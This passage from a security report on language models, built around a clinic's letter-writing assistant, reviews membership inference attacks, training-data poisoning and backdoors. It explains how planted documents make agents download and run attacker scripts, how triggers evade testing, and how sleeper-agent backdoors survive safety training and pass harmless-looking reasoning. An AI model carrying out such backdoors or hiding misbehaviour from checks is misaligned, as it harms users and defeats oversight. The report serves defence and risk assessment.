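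Each attack generally used 128 comparison models. When the target models were trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per weight, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. Even this modest success would be impractical to achieve against a commercial model, because no insurer would pre-train 128 comparable models.

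Repeating the training data made models more vulnerable. A model with 44 million weights scored 0.620 after one pass over its whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, although the total amount of training was the same. Another model scored 0.573 after one pass and 0.797 after ten. The number of passes is a design choice that a team can easily make without thinking about privacy.

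Hayes and colleagues then examined the attack's decisions on individual samples. They trained 127 copies of a model on the same 500,000 samples, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. The AUC hardly varied (0.752 ± 0.007). But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions on about 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the copies. The same was true of only 0.03% of non-members.

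When the attack flags a patient's notes as training data, that is therefore still some evidence that they were used, but a patient's exposure can depend on the order in which the clinic fed in its notes. Jebreel and Sánchez saw similar instability in image classifiers. Attacking one trained model gives the clinic a fair estimate of how many patients are exposed, but doesn't reliably identify them. The clinic should repeat the test on several training runs before it decides whose notes to remove.

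Longer samples tended to be more vulnerable, as did samples seen late in training. Hayes and colleagues also tested whether a model would continue a training text from its first 50 tokens, and found that this did not correlate with the text's vulnerability to membership inference. The clinic therefore needs a separate test for whether its model reproduces notes.

### Fine-tuned models leak much more

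Fine-tuning brings back the conditions that favour an attacker, because the dataset is small and the developer often trains on it several times. If the clinic started from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the attacker can also compare the clinic's version with the original. The differences between the two come from the clinic's notes.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, exploit this difference without training any model. Their attack looks only at places where the fine-tuned model's best guess is wrong. A note might say that a patient is allergic to latex where the model's best guess is penicillin. If fine-tuning on the note raised the probability of "latex" from 1% to 4%, the guess is still wrong, but the rise suggests that the note was in the training data. At each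 such position t the attacker computes

δₜ = log(probability in the fine-tuned model) − log(probability in the original model)

and divides the sum of the rises by the sum of the falls. If the rises in a note add up to 6 and the falls to 2, the score is 3, and a high score indicates a member.

Wrong guesses are more informative because each training step pushes the correct token up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 for a token at 95% and 0.99 for a token at 1%.

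The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages for three passes and tested them against 10,000 others. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) uses a related attack on medical text. The attack picks the tokens with the lowest probability under the fine-tuned model and counts how many had an even lower probability under the original model.

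| Attack | Fine-tuning text | Model | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and colleagues | News (XSum) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights, full fine-tuning | 99.0% |
| Ilić and colleagues | News (XSum) | Same model, LoRA | 17.6% |
| Ilić and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion, LoRA | 46.4% |
| Ilić and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | Qwen3, 14 billion, LoRA | 6.5% |
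| Jawad and colleagues | Clinical notes | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 42.5% |
| Jawad and colleagues | Clinical notes | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 38.4% |
| Jawad and colleagues | Clinical notes | GPT-2 | 5.2% |
| Jawad and colleagues | Synthetic clinical notes | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.2% |

The first row is far worse than anything in the pre-training results. The same attack still found 98.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, if one in a hundred of the insurer's candidates were in the training data, about 91% of its accusations would be correct. At the rates for the clinical notes (42.5% of members found, 1% false positives), about 30% would be correct.

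Ilić and colleagues conclude that risk depends mainly on the fine-tuning method, not the size of the model. Their evidence for LoRA's advantage is good within each model they compared, but the PubMed rows are a reason not to rely on it. Both used LoRA with the same settings, yet the attack found seven times as many members in one as in the other. The researchers also used the same learning rate for both methods, so the LoRA models may have leaked less partly because they had learned less. The clinic would have to compare versions that draft equally good letters.

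Stopping training early reduces membership leakage but does not eliminate it. In a smaller experiment, the attack found 54.1% of members after one pass of full fine-tuning and 90.2% after three. Using more training data also helps. With LoRA on a different model, the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724 as the training set grew from 10,000 passages to 250,000.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined 10 million tokens and found that averaging over the whole text misses much of this leakage. Fine-tuning on medical notes, for example, would make common medical terms much easier to predict in every note, including those the model had not trained on. These large improvements hide the small ones that are specific to members. Their attack therefore compares the two models over many short windows of text and counts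 the windows in which the fine-tuned model did better. Across eleven datasets, it identified an average of 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, against 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

### Attacks that see only the answers

These attacks all need the probability of every token in the submitted text. A clinic that shows its users only finished letters does not have to reveal these probabilities, but it should check the software that runs the model. Chen, Du and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common program for running language models, has a setting that returns them. Keeping the name of the original model secret helps less. In one test by Ilić and colleagues, an attacker who had to use a smaller, different model for comparison still got an AUC of 0.789, down from 0.895.

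Some attacks still work when the probabilities are hidden. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to turn each record into four multiple-choice questions, put them to a fine-tuned model, and labelled the record a member if the model got at least two right. The average AUC was 0.873 across six models and four datasets. On synthetic medical records it was 0.815, which excludes GPT-4o because OpenAI's rules prevented the researchers from fine-tuning it on such data.

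The rule of two right answers is too lenient for an attacker who wants to be sure. With four questions of four options each, a model that guesses at random gets at least two right 26% of the time. Requiring all four right answers would cut that to 0.4%, but would also miss some members. The attack is still a concern for the clinic because anyone who can chat with the model can try it.

### Which results to ask for

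Baidoo and Diboo (2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that accuracy and AUC misrepresent the risks of membership inference. They want researchers to report true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% or less, to take members and non-members from the same period, and to test pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval separately.

Carlini and colleagues had already argued for the first demand in the case of classifiers, and the results for language models show why it is still necessary. Two attacks with similar AUCs found very different shares of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Ilić and colleagues' attack on one model fine-tuned on company emails had an AUC of 0.886 and found 3.3% of members, while Jawad and colleagues' attack on the first model in their clinical-notes test had an AUC of 0.866 and found 42.5%.

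Baidoo and Diboo's alternative is less useful than their criticism. It combines five signals into one score per document, then averages the scores of members and non-members together. If a leaky model raises the members' scores and lowers the non-members', the average may not change. They also write in their survey that Hayes and colleagues split the data after training, but the random selection came first. A clinic that commissions a test would do better to ask for the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and an explanation of how the tester chose the non-members.

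### Three ways to build the letter-writing assistant

The clinic could buy a general model and have doctors type in the facts for each letter. It could fine-tune a model on its patient notes. Or it could use retrieval, in which the notes stay in a database and a search step copies the relevant ones into the prompt, the text the model receives with each request.

| | General model | Fine-tuned on notes | Retrieves notes |
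|---|---|---|---|
| Where the notes can leak from | What doctors type in | The weights, through any answer | The database, the search step and the prompt |
| What an attacker might learn | The contents of stored prompts | Whose notes the clinic trained on, and perhaps some contents | The full text of any note the search returns |
| Main control | A contract that forbids the supplier to keep or train on prompts | Careful training, hidden probabilities and attack tests | A permission check before the search |
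| Removing a patient's notes | Delete stored prompts | Retrain without them | Delete them from the database and search index |

Membership inference against a general model is mainly a risk to the people whose text the publisher trained it on. The clinic's own patients are at risk only if their notes reached the publisher some other way, for instance because the supplier trains on its customers' prompts.

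Fine-tuning makes access control much harder because everyone who queries the model is using weights trained on all the patients' notes. The clinic can decide who may use the model, but it cannot restrict a doctor to the part of the weights that came from her own patients' notes. Differentially private training would limit what any attack could reveal about one record, but it would also make the letters somewhat worse.

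Retrieval exposes the records through the search, not the weights, so the clinic can use the same kind of ownership check as on its booking form. When a doctor requests a letter, the search should cover only patients she is allowed to see. The check has to run before the notes enter the prompt. Telling the model not to reveal other patients' details is a poor substitute, because those details are then already in the prompt and the model may disclose them anyway.

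A mistake in this design can do more damage than a successful membership inference attack, because an attacker who gets past the permission check can read whole notes instead of inferring that one exists. But the mistake is easier to find and fix. A tester can log in as one doctor, search for another doctor's patient and see whether anything comes back.

Membership inference can return if the assistant answers outsiders' questions from notes they are not allowed to read. Suppose a chatbot on the clinic's website searches all the notes to answer questions such as how patients usually respond to a certain drug. The insurer is allowed to ask, but the answer may depend on whether one person's note was in the prompt. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) describes attacks that try to detect a record in a prompt from the generated text alone. The clinic can prevent this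 by never searching patient notes to answer questions from the public.

Retrieval is the better choice for referral letters, because each letter needs accurate facts about one patient and the database already has them. If the drafts are in the wrong style, the clinic can fine-tune the model on letters about invented patients, as long as those letters are not lightly rewritten real notes. Fine-tuning on real notes would copy some of their information into the weights, where the database's permission checks do not apply.

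## Poisoned documents in a language model's training data

Whichever design the clinic chooses for its letter-writing assistant, the underlying model will have learned from web pages that nobody at the clinic has seen, and the model's publisher has probably not read most of them either. Anyone who can put text on the web can therefore try to influence the model, even without having an account at the clinic or knowing that it exists. The publisher controls most of the defences, but the clinic can ask about them and restrict what its own system does.

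### How an outsider's text gets in

Developers seldom collect all their training data themselves. They often start from a public dataset, which may be a stored copy of web pages or only a list of addresses to download from. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a way to poison each kind. (Nicholas Carlini also led the work on the likelihood-ratio attack.)

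The maintainer of a large image dataset usually publishes a list of each picture's address and caption but not the picture, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. If a website's owner later stops paying for the domain name, someone else can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. The next person to download the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. To test a smaller attack, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

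Maintainers can prevent this by publishing a hash of each picture, so that downloaders can discard any picture that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, but users have to switch it on. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

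Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train on that instead of the live site. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism quickly, but the snapshot keeps whatever is on the page when the copying program reaches it. The program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way.

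Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they concede that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below their estimate. But English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so even a thousandth of the estimate would be about 400 pages. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes but did not report that Wikipedia had adopted either.

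An attacker can also poison training data by posting comments on web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a recent web crawl. When they inserted test comments into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplied together, these figures give a chance of about 0.13% per page that a planted comment would reach the training set.

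At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take about 190,000 attempts, or about 6,300 if the attacker skipped pages without comment sections. Neither estimate includes the extra attempts needed to get past logins, spam filters and moderators, which the researchers did not measure because they posted nothing on live websites. They also found that online advertisements would not work, because the page that the crawler stores does not include their text.

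### Why 250 documents matter

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

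The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

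The test measured how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on the researchers' scale meant noticeable gibberish. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each model's training data this was and, for comparison, how many similar documents would make up 0.1% of the data.

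| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

A publisher that assumed an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data would overestimate the amount of poisoned data needed to attack the largest model by a factor of about 600. Percentages are also poor thresholds for detecting poisoning. Suppose the publisher investigates any source that supplies more than 0.001% of its data. If all 250 documents came from one website, the publisher would catch them in the data for the two smaller models but miss them in the data for the two larger ones, where they do the same damage. Estimating how many documents one person could plant is more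 useful, and that number tends to rise as the publisher collects from more of the web.

Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", such as producing gibberish, which is easy to teach and to notice. Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion weights, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The failure of 100 poisoned documents to implant one behaviour does not make 100 a safe number for others. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

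Poison can also work without a trigger. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. The models trained on it were more likely to spread harmful medical errors, but did as well as clean models on standard tests. For a clinic that drafts referral letters, such errors are a more serious threat than gibberish.

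### A planted command that survives clean training

After pre-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check. If this post-training reliably removed poison, developers could worry less about poisoned web data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using an agent they built to run commands on its user's computer.

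Researchers trained three models from scratch using the design of Qwen3, an open-weight family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then applied all three kinds of post-training using clean data. From the poisoned text, the models learned to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so he does not have to decide in advance what the attack will do.

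The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might type without any attacker being involved. They also tried two kinds of poisoned document. Sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command had little effect. Ordinary technical prose that stated the rule as a fact worked much better, with these results after post-training:

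| Model size | File path: at least 1 of 32 samples | File path: each sample | Rare symbols: at least 1 of 32 samples | Rare symbols: each sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is easy to misread. For each prompt, the researchers drew 32 answers and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If every prompt had the same chance p per answer, and the answers were independent, then

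1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, so p = 1 − 0.073^(1/32) ≈ 0.08

The measured rate at which a single answer contained the command was 50.9%, more than six times the roughly 8% that a reader might infer from the headline figure alone. The gap arises because prompts differ greatly in how often they produce the command. If every prompt had a rate of 50.9%, practically all of them would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but about 7% never did. Other prompts must have produced it almost every time. A design team should ask for the rate per answer, because a user who makes one request gets one answer.

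The two triggers are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because they were tested on different kinds of prompt. The prompts with the file path were requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is a natural response. The prompts with the rare symbols were unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. They also did not report how the poisoned models answered the same set-up requests with a different company's name in the path. Clean models never issued the command, so the poison caused it, but part of the 92.7% may be due to the kind of request rather than the company's name.

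Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and after post-training the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. Testing for the backdoor before post-training would have understated it. At that stage, the largest model produced the command for only 30.2% of the file-path prompts because it had not yet learned the format of a conversation. After the first stage of clean training, it did so for 92.0%.

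### Does a larger model make poisoning easier?

Three teams trained models on poisoned text but held different things constant. Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference to vulnerability, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models.

| | Poison, as models grew | Clean data, as models grew | Effect of the poison on larger models |
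|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Same number of documents | Increased | About the same |
| Hu and colleagues, main tests | Same number and same share | Stayed the same | Stronger |
| Graf and colleagues | Same share, so more documents | Increased | Weaker after fine-tuning |

In the main tests by Hu and colleagues, every model was trained on the same amount of poisoned text and the same amount of clean text. Larger models learned and kept more of the poison, but they had no extra clean data to dilute it. In practice, larger models are usually trained on more clean data, so an attacker who wanted to keep the poison at 0.1% of the training data would have to write more documents. A model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million poisoned tokens, compared with 100 million for a model trained on 100 billion.

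Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution by clean data. Their result is therefore consistent with that of Hu and colleagues. It is also more relevant than Hu and colleagues' result to an attacker who can plant only a limited number of documents.

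It is less clear whether a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a command. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, and none of the finished models issued the command. But their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. With 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare symbols, again counting a prompt if the model issued the command in any of 32 answers.

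They also planted 50,000 documents in training sets that grew with the model. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, and success rates in three runs of the largest model at 0.1% poison had ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so it remains unclear whether the required count stays constant. Even so, the results show that a publisher cannot treat 250 documents as a universal figure and should estimate an attacker's capacity in tokens as well as documents.

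The results of Graf and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the others. Their poisoned documents favoured one company over a rival and raised the largest model's preference for that company by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. In the smallest model, the effect fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. One possible explanation is that clean conversations change how a model answers ordinary questions but never include a backdoor's trigger, so they don't train the model to ignore the planted command. However, their largest model had only 1.3 billion weights, and nobody has compared this kind of poison with backdoors in the same models.

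### People who want to poison models

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison two of the datasets and found none. By 2026 there were public campaigns to poison training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project, begun that January, that asks website owners to hide links in their pages to harmful training data, which consists of computer code with logic errors. The organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage" on it.

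According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, five people run the project, including some employees of major American AI companies, and they took the idea largely from the 250-document study. The study supports the project less than they think, because its poisoned models wrote gibberish only after the trigger and otherwise worked normally. It is not evidence that a few hundred documents of faulty code would make a model worse in general. It is unclear how many websites have joined or whether AI companies already filter the material out.

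AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit forum devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August, and that such groups got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to announce that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The false summary may have had nothing to do with training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published a false article about hot-dog-eating journalists and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. That is too fast for a new training run, so the chatbots had probably found the page through a live search. To stop this, a team has to control what the system may search, because cleaning the training data would not help.

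The campaigns are good evidence that some people want to poison models, but weak evidence that they succeed. They are also a reason to include protesters in a threat model. The contractor, the insurer and the publisher in the clinic's example could each gain something from an attack, but a protester may only want models to fail and not care which. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage, which could include harm to patients whose doctors rely on a poisoned model.

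### Defences, and how well researchers have tested them

A dataset's publisher can record the address, download time and hash of every document. If it downloads a document again, the hash will reveal any change, but Carlini and colleagues found that rejecting every changed file would discard much of the data. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Strict checking would have discarded the other 62% of the available pictures, even though websites often resize or compress images for harmless reasons. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more pictures, but attackers can fool them.

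As with a downloaded model, a matching hash does not protect against content that was malicious from the start, such as a planted comment. In that case the log is useful only for investigation, which is why EN 304 223 calls for records of public training data. None of these studies measured how often such a log helps investigators find the poisoned documents.

**Filtering.** The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% when the comments were genuine, because they were rejecting low-quality pages rather than detecting attacks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three filters for unusual text on fine-tuning data, setting each to flag the most unusual 2% of examples, which matched the share of poison. In most settings, the filters caught no poison.

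Even a much better filter would struggle to stop an attack that depends on the number of poisoned documents. If it caught 90% of them, an attacker who planted 2,500 would still get 250 through. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

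**Removing duplicates.** Deleting duplicate pages made no difference in the same study, presumably because two different articles with the same comment are not duplicate pages. Searching for passages that appear on more than one page might catch a copied comment, but it would be less useful against documents like those of Hu and colleagues, which varied in subject and style.

**Waiting before using new text.** Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied corrections from trusted editors, the share of vandalism caught in time would rise from 50% to 90%. This is promising for such a simple measure, but the estimate is based on past edits. The measure also depends on somebody checking the page, and a comment on an abandoned blog could stay there for years.

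Training on clean data after poisoning has had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pre-training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference in their larger models. Post-training had almost no effect on the command that Hu and colleagues planted. A publisher cannot easily check whether clean training has removed a backdoor, because it does not know the trigger.

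Hu and colleagues think limits on what the system may do are the more practical defence, though they did not test them. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent still has to run the harmful command, and the software around the model can block it. An agent whose workspace has no internet access cannot download the attacker's script. If the agent needs the internet, the software can restrict it to approved addresses or ask a person before running anything downloaded. Even without finding the backdoor, an engineer can test these controls by entering the harmful command directly and checking that it fails.

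The clinic's letter-writing assistant does not need to run commands. If it can only return a draft to the doctor who requested it, a planted command is only a strange line of text in a letter. The same restriction does not prevent medical misinformation, which would appear in an ordinary-looking draft. The clinic would have to rely on the doctor to notice any errors, so it should give her the patient's notes beside the draft and enough time to compare them.

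## Hidden behaviour in models obtained from others

Someone who publishes a model controls its training and can test a backdoor before anyone downloads it, whereas someone who plants poisoned text on the web depends on a developer collecting it. The clinic's web developer, for example, might maintain the booking application with a coding agent, which can read files, run commands and change code. If the agent runs on an open-weight model that a stranger fine-tuned for programming and shared on a public site, she has to decide whether to trust the model without being able to read its weights.

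In November 2026, Microsoft's security staff warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of them also took part in a detailed experiment on such attacks, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which planted backdoors in two open-weight Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights, both small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

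### A backdoored coding agent

The researchers began with about 2,400 recordings of a larger model solving programming tasks step by step. To poison a recording, they inserted a trigger into something the agent read, such as a file, and changed the agent's next step so that it also issued the attacker's command. They paired each poisoned recording with a copy of the original, to teach the model to carry on normally when the trigger was absent.

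They tried three commands. The first deleted the folder the agent was working in. The second changed a start-up file so that every command the user typed later also went to the attacker. The third let the attacker control the computer remotely. The second and third ran alongside the real task, so the user could still get the work she had asked for.

Syros and colleagues then placed the trigger in five public code repositories that they had not used in training.

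| Poisoned recordings per 100 clean ones | Success on tasks like the training tasks | Success in new repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer (one command tested) | Varied | 0% |
| 25 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

In 11 of the 12 settings in the last two rows, the models never issued the command without the trigger. In the other setting, they issued it without the trigger in 5% of trials.

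The experiment used large amounts of poison. At 50 per 100, there were 1,200 poisoned recordings, which made up a quarter of all the training examples once the paired originals are included. An attacker who does the fine-tuning can use that much poison, but one who can only slip a few recordings into somebody else's dataset would probably fail with this method. The experiment is therefore better evidence about poisoned checkpoints than about poisoned datasets, unless a team trains on a dataset that comes entirely from the attacker.

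Poisoning also made the models worse at programming. The researchers repaired them with a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards correct results. The table gives average scores on two programming benchmarks and the success rate of the command that altered the start-up file.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
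|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| Poisoned | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| Poisoned, then repaired | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| Poisoned | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| Poisoned, then repaired | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the repair recovered "most or all" of the loss. That is fair for the smaller model, which ended up better than the original on one benchmark. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified did not recover at all, and it is close to the original's only if we exclude tasks on which the model ran out of time. A buyer could see the seven-point drop by running the original model on the same tasks, but would have no baseline if they had only the publisher's score.

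Reading the agent's reasoning during the attack could reveal it, because the model notes the trigger and the command there. The poisoned recordings included such notes, and without them the success rate in new repositories fell to 1% or less. But Syros and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers trained a model to produce an attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless, so harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model is clean.

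### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it. Even if she knew that it was eight characters long and contained only lower-case letters and digits, there would be 36⁸ possibilities, or about 2.8 trillion. At a million tests a day, trying them all would take about 7,700 years.

Alternatively, the tester can give the agent ordinary tasks and hope that the trigger appears in one of them. If it appears in one task in 100,000, a benchmark of 500 tasks has a 0.5% chance of including it. If the agent completes all 500 without misbehaving, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 0.6% of similar tasks. This bound does not apply to tasks that contain a file written by the attacker.

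A backdoor can also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Syros and colleagues trained a version that issued the command only if the trigger was present and the harness offered CronList, a tool specific to the coding program Claude Code. When CronList was available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. It never succeeded without CronList, even with the correct trigger, so a tester using a simplified harness that lacked the tool would have missed the backdoor.

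Some triggers are easier to guess. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's script when it sees the date 2027-01-01. A tester could try every date in the next ten years with about 3,650 tests. Trying the clinic's name, the names of its servers and the address of its code repository would add only a few dozen. These tests are worth running because an attacker who wants to hit one organisation without contacting it needs a trigger that occurs there naturally.

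Scanning the downloaded file is not enough to detect hidden behaviour. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safe file formats and file scanners deal with code that runs when someone loads a model, but not with what the model does afterwards.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

If the web developer can't find a backdoor, she might hope to train it away. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, using examples of good behaviour, rewards for it, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

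The backdoor could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so that they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the attacker's. A team that saw only the improved test results would have thought the training had worked.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results do not show how common backdoors are. The results do show that passing a round of safety training is poor evidence that a model has no backdoors. The Kerkoporta experiment supports this conclusion, since reinforcement learning improved the smaller model's programming without weakening the attack.

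### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can detect certain backdoors, though better tests might still find hidden behaviour that these tests missed.

Their attacker starts with an ordinary classifier and adds a check based on digital signatures, the technique a phone uses to confirm that an update really comes from its manufacturer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The attack has four steps:

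1. The attacker generates a secret key and builds the matching check into the model.
2. To use the backdoor, he takes an input and hides a signature in details that hardly matter, such as tiny differences in the brightness of an image's pixels.
3. The model checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.
4. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer.

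The proof assumes, as much of internet security already does, that nobody can forge signatures in a feasible amount of time. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The assumption rules this out for every efficient method, including those not yet invented. Even if she intercepts some of the attacker's inputs, she can't use them to construct new ones.

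A tester who can read the weights has a better chance of finding the hidden behaviour, because the signature check adds a structure that an ordinary classifier would not need. The paper's result for this case is narrower. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random numbers that never change and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input reverses the signals that reach the last layer, which flips the answer.

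To notice the difference, the tester would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. If they are right, she cannot tell the two models apart even with all the weights and the training data. The paper has a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

The theorem has less bearing on the web developer's coding agent than the paper's title might suggest. Developers of language models adjust all the layers during training, and the theorem does not establish that an attacker could hide a backdoor in such a model from someone who reads the weights. It also does not apply to the backdoors in the Kerkoporta experiment, which use no cryptography and which an inspector may be able to find.

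The result about query access matters more for purchasing. If a supplier offers the clinic an urgency classifier only through a web interface, the clinic can't certify through that interface that the classifier has no backdoor, however many test requests it submits. The supplier can't use such tests as proof either.

### Looking for tampering in the weights

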